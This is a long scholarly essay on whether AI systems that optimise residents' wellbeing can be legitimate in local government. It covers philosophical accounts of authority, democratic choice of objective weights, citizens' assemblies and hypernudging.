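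Frontline staff provide another check. A housing officer may know that a tenant has stopped paying rent because she is in hospital. The Swiss caseworkers who didn't change their choices when given predictions would have blocked bad advice along with any good advice. Officials can be lazy or prejudiced, and people they treat badly may do better under a uniform rule. Automation most harms people whose circumstances don't show up in the data. Constant adjustment of the system makes this harder to fix, because staff who learn where it goes wrong in March may find that it goes wrong somewhere else by June.

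### Which problems the state notices

Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi studied SISFOH, the system Peru uses to assess household poverty and decide who qualifies for social support. They argue that AI can change how governments define social problems and decide who deserves help, partly because officials must first turn complicated lives into data (LSE, *How algorithms shape who the state sees*).

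A wellbeing optimizer would do this too, and its list of possible actions would further limit what it considers. Suppose an app serves 300 unhappy tenants of a damp council block. It can offer one a sleep course and another a walking group, but it can't repair the block, so it will never recommend repairs.

Fabian and Pykett warn that treating bad feelings can reduce the anger that leads to reform. Their example is a mental health policy for homeless people that weakens what might have become a campaign for affordable housing. Targeting individuals adds to this danger. If a council offered counselling to every tenant in a block, the tenants would at least see that they had a problem in common. If each tenant gets a different message, or none, they may not find out that their neighbours have the same problem.

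The council's records could also show that 300 unhappy people live in the same building, which a caseworker who handles a few of them might miss. But somebody would have to ask for that analysis, because a system built only to match residents with offers would not produce it.

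## Would good results be enough to make such a system legitimate?

Most objections to governing by wellbeing measures assume that something goes wrong, such as a bad proxy or a rigged figure. Suppose the council's optimizer works. After three years, average life satisfaction among the town's 80,000 adults is 0.3 points higher than in similar towns without the system. The figure comes from an independent survey that the system never used as a target, and no group of residents is worse off. The gain is 24,000 WELLBYs a year. By the estimates of Frijters and colleagues, that is equivalent to preventing a year of unemployment for about 52,000 workers.

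Nobody voted for the system or agreed to it, but some philosophers think results like these could still give the council the right to run it.

### Judging power by what it achieves

In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, Arneson (2003) accepts, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic. But in his view, democracy is legitimate because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. If another way of governing reliably did better, this reason for preferring democracy would disappear.

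Philosophers call this view instrumentalism, and it rests partly on the idea that a vote gives its holder a share of power over other people's lives. According to a teaching handout, *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, Arneson holds that only good results can justify a right to significant power over others. We already think this way about parents, whose authority over a child depends on the child's good. Instrumentalists ask why a majority of voters should be different. If residents scrapped the optimizer because they disliked machines, some people would lose the debt advice and company that had been helping them, and it isn't obvious how the majority could justify that to them.

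But instrumentalists need a standard of good outcomes that doesn't depend on the democratic process, as Peter (2008) points out in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*. Such a standard is hard to find for a wellbeing optimizer. Whether the system did better by offering Ana a language course or Ben debt advice depended on whether a gain to someone scoring below 5 counted for more. If residents disagree about that, anyone who calls the results good is already taking a side.

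Arneson's test also requires comparing the system with every feasible alternative, including the same optimizer under elected councillors who can amend it or switch it off. That version would keep most of the benefits, and the councillors would have a reason to step in when a proxy went wrong. At Facebook, the people who could have fixed the ranking were also protecting the metric. So a careful instrumentalist would probably want democratic control, but only while it improved the results. If councillors kept diverting offers to marginal wards before elections, the same argument would favour removing their control.

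### Helping people act on their own reasons

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority must serve the people under it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out its two main conditions. Under the normal justification thesis, a person must act better on the reasons she already has by trying to follow the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Under the independence condition, it must matter more, on that subject, that she acts on the right reasons than that she decides for herself.

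Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. Members want the club to run well, the board is better placed to judge what that takes, and few members need to decide about toys for themselves. The ban therefore replaces the members' own reasons about toys, so they don't have to weigh the matter each time.

The system can pass this test on some subjects. Suppose Ben owes money to several lenders, and the system tells him which debt to pay first. He already has a reason to get out of debt, he is more likely to manage it by following the advice, and he loses little by not working out the order himself. On Raz's theory, the system could have authority over Ben's repayments even if no one had voted for it.

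That authority would be limited to one person on one subject, so it wouldn't cover Ana's debts if Ana were an accountant. The independence condition also excludes many of the decisions that most affect life satisfaction, such as whom to live with, because people have strong reasons to decide for themselves. The system might correctly predict that a resident would be happier divorced and still have no authority to bring about the divorce.

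The optimizer also adds up gains across the whole town. When it gives an offer to Ben instead of Ana, it isn't helping Ana act on her own reasons, unless one of them is a reason to accept a fair division. Whether the division is fair is a question of justice, and information about Ana's interests isn't enough to answer it.

Raz's theory is also about people who mean to follow an authority. If the app rearranges Ben's options without telling him, he has nothing to follow. The theory requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. Placani doubts they always can, partly because what would count as acting on better reasons is often vague. A good track record might be enough to support such beliefs, since passengers trust airlines without understanding jet engines. But the update rule keeps changing the optimizer, so part of its record comes from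 versions that no longer exist.

Hershovitz's *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test for political authorities. It seems better suited to a financial adviser, whom a client can ignore, than to a council whose decisions affect everyone.

### The magical decision box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues for a form of technocracy, or rule by technical experts, in which AI systems replace the experts. The argument's three premises are that we should judge policies by a society's fundamental values, that we should carry out the best ones, and that AI is better than people at finding them in certain complex areas. Sætra doesn't think today's AI could do this and asks readers to grant the last premise for the sake of argument.

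To test the argument, Sætra imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin. The box accepts goals and constraints and produces policies. Rigorous tests show that it beats human experts, with no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

Sætra considers five objections: people need political activity to live well, a government without participation isn't legitimate, machines can't make moral decisions, nobody can see how the system reasons, and nobody is accountable for it. Several of the replies compare the AI system with current government. Politicians already accept tax reforms whose economics they can't follow, and they judge those reforms by their effects. Few citizens take part in making policy now. Under an AI technocracy, citizens would still be shut out of policy details but could still debate society's values,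 which could make politics easier to understand and join. A human council or the system's producers could be held accountable for its decisions.

These replies have some force, but Sætra doesn't conclude that good results are enough. Sætra says people must also keep democratic control of society's fundamental goals, and there must be backup systems and human supervision. Sætra also leaves out questions of bias, privacy and freedom, and assumes that the AI doesn't govern through individualized nudges, but the council's app does.

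Goals and methods are also hard to separate in an optimizer. Residents could vote for "raise life satisfaction" as a goal, but the extra weight for people who score below 5 looks like a technical setting even though it determines who gets help. Sætra accepts that technical questions are political too.

Sætra's argument depends heavily on the box's unknown origin. Sætra argues that if no human made it, no group would have a reason to object to its rule. Real AI systems have makers, often with a profit motive, and putting such a system in power partly puts its makers in power. According to the University of Oslo, Sætra has since argued that if human involvement in politics really matters to us, we may need new and stronger defences of it.

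### Why knowing better doesn't put someone in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that even if someone knows better than everybody else, the others can still ask what makes that person the boss. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) apply the same idea to automated decisions. In their example, a person who invests well and cares about a friend who spends impulsively would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but has no right to take it over. Stone and Mittelstadt think many writers on AI overlook this when they treat accuracy, fairness, efficiency or expertise as grounds of legitimacy. Those qualities describe how well someone uses power, and a system could have all of them while the wrong people ran it.

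An instrumentalist could reply that the friend can manage alone, whereas a town needs one policy on debt advice and somebody has to decide it for everyone. The reply is fair. The example shows that competence isn't enough, but not what else a public authority needs.

Philosophers who base democracy on equality try to fill that gap. Niko Kolodny objects to hierarchy itself. If some people decide for others who lack equal influence, the deciders stand above the rest, however kindly they rule. Democracy avoids this by giving everyone equal influence over decisions that bind them. Thomas Christiano starts from the fact that people disagree about what is good for them and tend to see other people's interests through their own. Residents told that the weights treat them all equally must take the designers' word for what equality means, but they can see for themselves whether they had an equal say.

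Critics can point out that influence is never equal in practice. One vote among 80,000 counts for little, and officials and wealthy donors have far more sway. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this, but they think legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect democratic decision can still provide some of it.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) separates the questions of what power is for, how people exercise it, and who holds it. Lazar thinks power over others always raises objections based on freedom, social equality and a community's control of its own affairs. Good ends may outweigh those objections but can't fully answer them unless the right people also use the power in the right way.

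Covid contact tracing shows the difference between good results and legitimacy. For tracing apps to work properly on most phones, governments needed Bluetooth technology that Apple and Google controlled. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't feed information to human contact tracers. Lazar sets aside whether they struck the right balance and objects that two companies made a choice that belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

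Lazar also explains why small effects can add up to a lot of power. A slight push to each voter can decide an election when the electorate is evenly split. The council's messages could add up in the same way, even though each is too small to debate.

Results still matter. Stone and Mittelstadt note that apartheid South Africa's government was plainly illegitimate, but that it was still right for the state to enforce its laws against murder. Similarly, if residents had come to rely on an unauthorized optimizer for help, the council might do wrong by switching it off overnight. It would still have to let residents decide whether to use the system, as it should have done at the start.

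Success can also make it harder to offer residents that decision. If the app handles advice and bookings for ten years, the council may lose the staff who knew how to do the work. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency hide a growing dependence. Residents could then vote to end the system and find that the council couldn't manage without it. The Living Library's *From algorithmic efficiency to democratic legitimacy* summarizes a paper by Duche-Pérez and colleagues, which sensibly requires the responsible institutions to keep both the authority and the capacity to suspend or withdraw a system. For a council, that means paying for some staff and skills it doesn't currently need.

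### Consent, public reason and democratic authorization

If good results don't give a system the right to rule, that right has to come from something else. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three possible sources and expect different ones to suit different systems.

Consent makes power over people an extension of their own choices. To count, it must be informed and voluntary. Residents often don't know that an automated system is involved, and even a good explanation may not tell them how the system will affect them. Many also have no real alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) recounts David Hume's example of a man carried onto a ship against his will. Staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority, since his only other option is to jump into a stormy sea. If a council's app is the only way to apply for housing, using it doesn't show that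 residents agree to everything it does.

Stone and Mittelstadt think consent can legitimize low-stakes systems that people can easily do without, such as an optional feature that suggests walking groups. Consent works worst for people who are poor or marginalized, because they have the fewest alternatives. These are often the people a wellbeing optimizer is most meant to reach.

Public reason, an idea from John Rawls, requires those in power to justify the basic rules of society with reasons that no reasonable citizen would reject, such as equal political rights and freedom of speech. Such reasons could rule out an optimizer that ignored the lives of a religious minority, but they settle few of the details that largely make up an optimizer. For example, no reason that everyone must accept shows that gains below 5 should count one and a half times instead of twice. Stone and Mittelstadt allow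 for exceptions, such as a small professional group whose members share many beliefs, or systems so important that they become part of society's basic structure. A town of 80,000 people with different faiths and incomes is unlikely to qualify for the first exception. A national optimizer might qualify for the second, but its weights would still need to be settled.

Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorization, which rests on an equal say for everyone. It can settle a matter even when residents still disagree. Voters needn't make technical decisions. Parliament, for example, licenses insurers, sets their capital requirements and bans discrimination, but leaves them to price each policy. Elected bodies could likewise set limits on AI systems and let experts work within them. Candidates would have to say what they planned to do, and people would need regular elections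 and appeals to hold them to it.

An elected council might reply that it already has this authority, since it runs the services the app supports. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that existing powers don't need fresh approval, so an AI system that only sent bin reminders could rely on the last election. But they argue that when automation changes who holds power or what kind of power they hold, it creates a new relationship that does need approval. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees, arguing that AI usually operates inside institutions that were already coercive.

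A case from Poland supports Stone and Mittelstadt. An AI system there recommends how to allocate resources to maximize employment, and officials are supposed to review its advice. According to *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, they question fewer than 1% of its recommendations. This may be because the advice is good. But if officials almost never depart from it, whoever designed the system has gained influence that no voter gave them, even though the officials' formal powers have not changed.

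### What public acceptance can prove

A council could not settle these arguments by asking residents whether they accept the system. That would measure perceived legitimacy, the belief of those affected that power over them is rightful, and such beliefs can be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect more such mistakes about automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, computers seem objective, and companies keep the workings secret.

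Wuttke and colleagues tested how people in the UK react to AI in government. In their experiment, 1,198 participants from an online panel each read three short descriptions of public services, covering tax, welfare and bail decisions. Each description was randomly assigned to show either human officials doing the work or an AI system doing it with clear benefits. Some of the AI versions added a paragraph warning that the government would come to depend on the system, that people would struggle to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could easily see how it reached them. Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7.

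Reading only about the benefits of AI raised people's average trust in their government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised their sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5. Among people who read any of the three paragraphs about AI's risks, the sense of losing control rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below its level under human officials. Between 66% and 71% of these readers then wanted the state to use less AI.

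In a separate pre-test with 301 people, the paragraph on dependence raised agreement by 1.57 points that the government could no longer function without AI, so readers had taken in the warning. But they were judging descriptions of services they hadn't used. Someone who has just read that decisions are hard to challenge will naturally report having less control. None of the versions described an AI system with an effective appeals process, so the experiment can't show whether better rules would restore the feeling of control.

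People can also come to accept power for poor reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China, where legal form alone, without guarantees of rights or independent courts, made respondents see policies as more legitimate, even online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as giving people a voice, had a larger effect.

Abiri thinks governments should care about public acceptance, and uses "legitimacy" to mean public recognition that power is rightful. On this view, even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a crisis if people didn't recognize anyone's right to run it. Social media gave people new ways to speak and organize, yet many came to ask why a handful of companies should set the rules. Abiri argues that law can help by placing decisions about AI in institutions people already recognize, explaining the rules in familiar forms,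 and giving people a credible way to have decisions reviewed. Abiri also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an organization publishes rules and holds consultations that change nothing.

Acceptance has particular practical value for a wellbeing optimizer, which relies on people to answer surveys honestly and keep using the app. If they stop trusting the system, its data get worse. Widespread rejection is also a reason to look for a fault that the designers missed. High approval is weaker evidence that all is well. Residents may approve because they haven't heard about the risks, as in the British experiment, or because the rules look official. And if people who feel satisfied with their lives are more likely to approve of whoever governs them, a successful optimizer would raise its own approval rating, whether or not anyone had the right to run it.

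## Who may choose the target and the weights?

An equal say is worth little unless it covers the choices that determine what the system does. In a wellbeing optimizer, many of those choices are about how much weight to give each person, as with Ana and Ben, and each indicator.

Suppose the council can afford one of two programmes and compares their effects on life satisfaction and on how safe people feel, both measured on a 0 to 10 scale. A befriending service (programme A) would raise average life satisfaction by 0.06 points and felt safety by 0.01. Better street lighting (programme B) would raise them by 0.02 and 0.04.

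| Weight on life satisfaction | Weight on felt safety | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.030 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.032 | B |

If *w* is the weight on life satisfaction and 1 − *w* the weight on safety, the programmes tie when:

0.06w + 0.01(1 − w) = 0.02w + 0.04(1 − w)

This gives 0.07w = 0.03, so the switch comes at w ≈ 0.43. Better research could correct the estimates of each programme's effects, which would move the switching point, but it couldn't determine which side of that point the council should be on.

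The choice of scale matters too. If the council had measured felt safety from 0 to 100, the same improvements would count as 0.1 and 0.4, and street lighting would win by 0.21 to 0.08 with equal weights. Whoever designs the questionnaire can therefore change the decision without changing the weights.

### What a gain to an unhappy person is worth

Both scores treat a point as worth the same whoever gains it. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, tested whether people agree. They asked 300 people in the UK, with quotas for age, sex and party, to rate descriptions of five lives. The best life belonged to someone who loves their job, family and sport, and the worst to someone too ill to work and always lonely. From best to worst, the median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

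Participants then acted as policymakers choosing between two policies. One would give everyone the same middling life, while the other would move most people up a step and the rest down a step. Participants knew they would live under the policy, but not which group they would be in. The researchers began with half the population losing out. If a participant refused the second policy, they lowered that share to one in five, then one in ten, and so on down to one in a million.

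In choices that didn't involve death, the median participant refused when one person in five would lose and accepted when one in ten would. Four people gain for each person who loses in the first case, and nine in the second, so the median participant treated a step down as between four and nine times as important as a step up. Because these ratios multiply along the scale, someone who gave that answer every time would count a move from 2 to 4 as worth at least 16 times a move from 6 to 8. With those weights, debt advice for Ben, who is at 3, would rank far above a language course for Ana, who is at 7.

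Overall, 87% of participants were averse to inequality in life satisfaction, and the strength of that aversion was unrelated to their politics. Cooper and colleagues think one reason may be that questions about life satisfaction don't provoke the partisan reactions that questions about money do.

They also calculated what score, if everyone in Britain had it, would be as good as the real, unequal distribution, which averages 7.45. The answer is 6.53 using the average strength of people's preferences and 5.69 using the median participant's. Both figures depend on how people react to tiny risks, which they tend to overestimate. Correcting for that reduced the gap between 7.45 and the equal score to between 0.30 and 0.74 points, and an extreme correction reduced it to 0.36 at most.

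The survey is good evidence that most people reject equal weights, but much weaker evidence about which weights they prefer. Cooper and colleagues leave the choice between their measures to further research and ethical debate. They also advise against letting any system that needs such figures run without human supervision, perhaps ever.

### Laws and consultations

A legislature can choose the goals itself. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven goals for Welsh public bodies, including a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales, and requires ministers to choose national indicators of progress. Britain's Office for National Statistics chose its own wellbeing measures after its 2010–11 consultation.

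Neither process gave the public a say in weights, because a list of indicators doesn't need any. A council that adopted a national list for an optimizer would have to add weights on which nobody had consulted the public.

Elected members could also vote on the weights, which would put the decision on record and give opponents something to challenge. But few councillors could say, in the abstract, whether a weight should be 0.4 or 0.5. They would have a better debate if officials showed them that the town would get street lighting if the weight is below 0.43 and a befriending service if it is above.

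### Asking people to make trade-offs

Economists can also work out weights from the choices people make between improvements in different aspects of wellbeing. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, collected over a million such choices from 3,358 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The choices covered 126 aspects of wellbeing, which the researchers had distilled from a list of more than 2,000.

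Participants rated aspects of their own lives from 0 to 100. They then chose between changes to two of them, such as 4 more points of one or 5 more points of the other, with everything else staying the same. Many such choices together show how much people value a point of each aspect compared with a point of any other.

A point of "your children's health" was worth 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect of wellbeing. Aspects related to family, financial stability and health were typically worth 5 to 20 times the average, while life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average. Benjamin and colleagues see this as a major limitation of relying on life satisfaction alone.

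Defenders of life satisfaction can reasonably reply that they use it as a summary of everything else. A parent whose child recovers from an illness, for example, will probably report a more satisfying life. The survey asked people to value extra satisfaction while their health, money and family stayed the same, which leaves out most of the reasons people become more satisfied. So the result is stronger evidence against an objective that gives life satisfaction a large weight alongside health than against one that uses life satisfaction alone.

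A council would face other problems if it copied weights from such a survey. The sample was whiter, more educated and poorer than the US population. People also differed far more within demographic groups than between them, so an average weight for pensioners would be wrong for many pensioners. Global public goods and aspects related to helping others ranked near the bottom, perhaps because people were thinking about their own lives rather than what a government should do. The right weights would also change as the system succeeded, because the value of an improvement depends on how much people already have.

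### Citizens' assemblies

Survey participants answer alone and quickly, whereas in a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lottery hear evidence and argue with each other before they decide. An assembly could debate whether safety should count for more than satisfaction, and its members could change their minds.

How much this matters depends on what happens to the assembly's decision. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) defines six "Democracy Levels" by how much power an organization has handed over to a democratic process. The last column applies them to the council.

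| Level | What the democratic process does | How the council would set its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Officials choose them |
| L1 | Informs the decision | An assembly gives advice, which officials interpret |
| L2 | Makes a decision that stands by default | The assembly's weights take effect unless the council vetoes them under rules fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The council can't veto the assembly's weights |
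| L4 | Starts automatically | A new assembly meets whenever, say, the system gains a new kind of action |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Public bodies that check each other decide when and how assemblies meet |

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system. Anthropic itself decided how to use the results. It trained a research model on an edited version of them and later used one of the principles to train a model it released.

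Higher levels aren't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an organization, whether a company or a government, to a process that is unrepresentative, poorly informed or easy for outsiders to manipulate may commit it to a bad decision. An elected council has a further reason for caution, because every adult in the town could vote for its members, while an assembly chosen by lottery might include only a hundred residents. At L2, the assembly would do the detailed work, and councillors would have to justify a veto to voters.

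AI tools might let far more people take part in choosing the target and the weights. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) concludes that parts of AI-assisted deliberation work in carefully designed settings, but that nobody has shown they work reliably across real deployments. It argues for systems that support people's deliberation and leave the decisions to them.

### Voting on a policy an AI designed

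Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested a different way of involving the public. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), they trained an AI system to design a policy that people would vote for.

The game had four players. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received an equal amount each, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. Players could keep their coins or put some into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a set of rules divided it among them. Splitting the fund equally let players benefit without contributing, while paying players in proportion to what they put in kept the richest far ahead. A third approach, called liberal egalitarian, paid players according to the share of their own coins that they contributed, so giving 2 coins out of 2 earned more than giving 5 out of 10.

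The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had played and voted. The AI system then tried many ways of dividing the fund and learned which won the simulated players' votes. Finally, new human players spent ten rounds under the AI's rules and ten under a rival set of rules, then voted on which to play again for money.

The AI's rules won 66.2% of votes against the equal split, 60.8% against payment in proportion to contributions, and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rules. Like the liberal egalitarian rules, they rewarded players for the share of their starting coins they gave, but they paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. They also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote. But when players' starting coins were most unequal, the AI's rules won 47.4% of votes against the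 liberal egalitarian rules, which was not a reliable advantage.

The players had experience of both options, which voters rarely have. But they chose between two finished policies, and the researchers had decided that the system should aim for the most votes. A town that voted this way on weights would be approving a result and leaving someone else to choose the goal.

Majority voting can also harm minorities, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge. They trained another version of the system on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal coins, it paid mostly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and all four ended up with less. The poorer majority needed the rich player's coins, which gave that player some protection. A housebound resident has nothing to withhold from the council, so a system designed to win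 votes could neglect her without consequence.

Koster and colleagues suggest building protections for minorities into the objective, like those in law. They also reject "AI government" and would leave policy decisions to elected representatives. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews other work that uses machine learning to design auctions and taxes.

### The weights in past decisions

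A council's choices imply weights even if it has never written any down. If it chose street lighting over the befriending service, and the estimated effects are right, it acted as if life satisfaction had a weight below 0.43. If it also chose a programme that raised satisfaction by 0.05 and safety by 0.01 over one that raised them by 0.02 and 0.03 respectively, it acted as if the weight was above 0.40. Together, the two decisions put the weight between 0.40 and 0.43.

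The economists Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight have developed a method that applies this reasoning to the weights on people as well as on outcomes. It uses machine learning to estimate how much each household gains from a programme, then compares these gains with the programme's priorities to find the weights that would make those priorities the best choice.

"(Machine) Learning What Policies Value" infers how much weight a policy gives to different people's welfare from who gets priority and how much each person benefits. The paper applies this method to PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme in Mexico. PROGRESA gave priority to Indigenous households, but these households also gained more from the programme than others did. After accounting for the larger gains, the paper finds that the implied weight on Indigenous households was lower than on other households.

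A council could use this method to show residents the weights implied by its past spending and ask whether they agree with them. But it shouldn't simply give those weights to an optimizer. The method depends on predicted gains, the weakest part of the system, and past decisions also reflect prejudice, tight budgets and lobbying.

### Nobody can choose the first rule neutrally

All these methods face a problem that Baum explains in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024). A society has no single set of combined values to discover. The designers of any process must first decide whose values count, how to identify them, and how to combine them. They can't settle these questions by asking society, because they would first need to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers.

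This weakens Koster and colleagues' claim that their approach relieves researchers of the burden of choosing an objective. They still chose majority voting, the rival policies, and players from two online platforms in the UK and the US.

Every democracy has the same problem, since no electorate voted on who would be in the first electorate. In practice, people use the existing rules to change them. A council can do the same by starting from the voting rules that already bind it, which aren't neutral but at least weren't chosen by the system's designers. Residents can then argue for changes, such as including 16-year-olds or people with no fixed address.

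Baum mainly worries that people will manipulate the result. Designers could count only the values of their allies or ask loaded questions, and in the most extreme case someone could kill opponents so that the system no longer counted their values.

Ordinary residents can also manipulate the choice of weights by exaggerating their preferences. Suppose an assembly of 100 people sets the weight on life satisfaction by averaging everyone's answers. Sixty members want 0.5 and forty want 0.4, so the average is 0.46 and the town chooses the befriending service. If the forty say 0.3, the average falls to 0.42 and the town chooses street lighting instead.

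The council could prevent this by using the median, which stays at 0.5 however low the forty go. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, which is one reason Cooper and colleagues got such different results from their average and median participants. A rule that nobody can exploit is also harder to design when many weights must be set at once.

The app could also interfere with the choice of its weights. It sends residents messages every day and learns which ones they respond to. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* counts large-scale persuasion among the risks that AI poses to democracy. The council should keep the app out of any debate about the app's weights.

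### Does more participation add legitimacy?

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, doubts that assemblies and votes on AI are worth having. He argues that most AI systems don't create a new need for legitimacy, and that existing institutions already do much of what campaigners for public participation want. He adds that participation takes time and money, which leads to injustices of its own. He also thinks it can create new moral blind spots and is the wrong response to the injustices that concern its supporters. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

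Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply that being heard matters even when it doesn't change the result, because it is part of treating people as equals. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Participants didn't find the algorithm fairer when its workings were explained, but they did when they could discuss and change the result, even though 80% of groups left it as it was. As Wielinga and Buijsman note, discussion may have shown people that the algorithm's result was already the best available. The study also measured perceived fairness rather than legitimacy.

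A stronger reply to the claim that existing institutions are enough comes from research on Dutch municipalities, which found that civil servants often developed algorithms under their own powers, without any policy decision by elected politicians. The existence of an elected council therefore doesn't mean that it chose the system. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a system wouldn't dominate people in this way if an elected government had ordered it, although it could still oppress a group whose views the government had ignored.

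Himmelreich rightly argues that marginalized people often lack the time and money to participate. They are also the people a wellbeing optimizer is most likely to target. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and finding other ways to represent people who are too ill to take part.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) accept in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that democratizing AI may have drawbacks, but argue that eight common arguments against it rest on misconceptions. For the council, much of the disagreement disappears if elected members debate the weights and vote on them in public, which is close to what Himmelreich wants. An assembly would then add little to a decision about bin reminders, and would be most useful where councillors have a stake in the result or where the people affected rarely vote.

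### When companies set the target

Companies are not elected, but governments can attach conditions to the help they give them. Wachter and colleagues propose requiring companies that seek public support for AI in the EU to predict measurable benefits for happiness and then answer for the results. Their definition of support includes tax breaks, access to land, water and electricity, and weaker regulation. *Royal Society Open Science* accepted the full paper, *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy* (2026), in August.

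The proposal has a clearer source of authority than Facebook had in 2018. Elected governments control public money, and a company that dislikes the conditions can turn the money down. In Computer Weekly's *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment*, Wachter also objects that governments often grant this help without properly consulting the people who pay for it.

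But the proposal does more to hold companies to a target than to give the public a say in choosing it. Wachter and colleagues take their three main determinants of happiness from psychology: close relationships, a sense of competence, and autonomy. An AI tutor might make pupils more competent while reducing the time they spend with classmates, and somebody would have to decide whether that counted as a benefit.

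Companies would also have a reason to predict whatever they could most easily achieve. Facebook could have made a sincere prediction in 2018, since its own researchers had found that people who exchanged more comments and messages felt less lonely. To discover that the prediction was wrong, a regulator would have needed its own measure of wellbeing and a comparison group of people whose feeds hadn't changed. It could then have demanded a grant back, but it could not have recovered what the whole industry had already gained from a weaker data protection law.

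Regulators may be tempted to use a ready-made index instead. Sivasathivel Kandasamy, an independent researcher, offers one in *The Human Utility Factor*, which multiplies three scores:

HUF = A × W × E

A is agency, which depends on employment, wages and how people use the hours that automation frees. E is economic stability. W is wellbeing, which Kandasamy calculates only from time with family and time for rest, so friendship, health and life satisfaction don't enter into it directly.

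Kandasamy writes that surveys should determine how much each kind of time counts, but his calculations give family time and rest an exponent of 0.5 each. A worker starts with 7 hours a week for family and 8 for rest. If automation frees 10 hours, splitting them equally gives a W of 1.67, and spending them all on family gives 1.56. With exponents of 0.8 for family and 0.2 for rest, the equal split gives a W of 1.70 and the family option gives 2.03, so the ranking reverses.

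These exponents affect how much redistribution a country needs before automation does any good. That threshold depends on whether the first hours of automation raise the score, and larger exponents make W rise faster. Kandasamy also claims, mistakenly, that the exponents have no effect on the threshold, since W starts at 1 whatever they are.

Multiplying the scores is meant to stop a gain in one from offsetting a loss in another. Kandasamy tested this by training AI agents to maximize HUF in a simulated economy with US-style settings. The agents automated 30 to 40 hours of work a week. W rose to between 2.0 and 2.4 and A fell to between 0.65 and 0.75, so the overall score went up even though wages fell below the level needed to live on. Multiplication prevents such trade-offs only when a score gets close to zero.

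Kandasamy concludes that governments should enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately from the score. The public would then need a say in that minimum as well as in the weights.

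## Must people be told how they are being steered?

Residents could vote on every weight in the council's objective and still not know how the app gets them to join a walking group. It might send the invitation on a Sunday evening, when a lonely resident tends to say yes. It might mention that the neighbours have signed up, or book a place automatically and leave the resident to cancel. None of these methods forces anyone to join, but most people would want to know about them.

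### From nudges to hypernudges

Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* made a cafeteria the standard example of a nudge. If the manager puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake, more customers take fruit, though the cake is still available at the same price. By one count, there are now more than 200 nudge units inside and outside governments.

In *'Hypernudge'*, Yeung (2017) defines a hypernudge as one that uses personal data to keep rearranging each person's choices in response to what that person and everyone else do. A speed hump, by contrast, is a fixed nudge that slows an ambulance as much as a reckless driver. Google Maps also leaves the driver free to turn the other way, but it tracks the car and the traffic and updates its suggestion immediately.

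*Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) defines a hypernudge more exactly, as a whole system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback. Personalization alone isn't enough. Some American school districts texted students different reminders depending on how far they had got with a financial aid form, and a short computer script could do that. A speed hump acts on a speeding driver once, whereas a driver who ignores Google Maps gets another instruction, and then another, until they comply or close the app. The council's optimizer is a hypernudge on this definition, because a resident who ignores the walking group on Sunday may get a different invitation on Tuesday.

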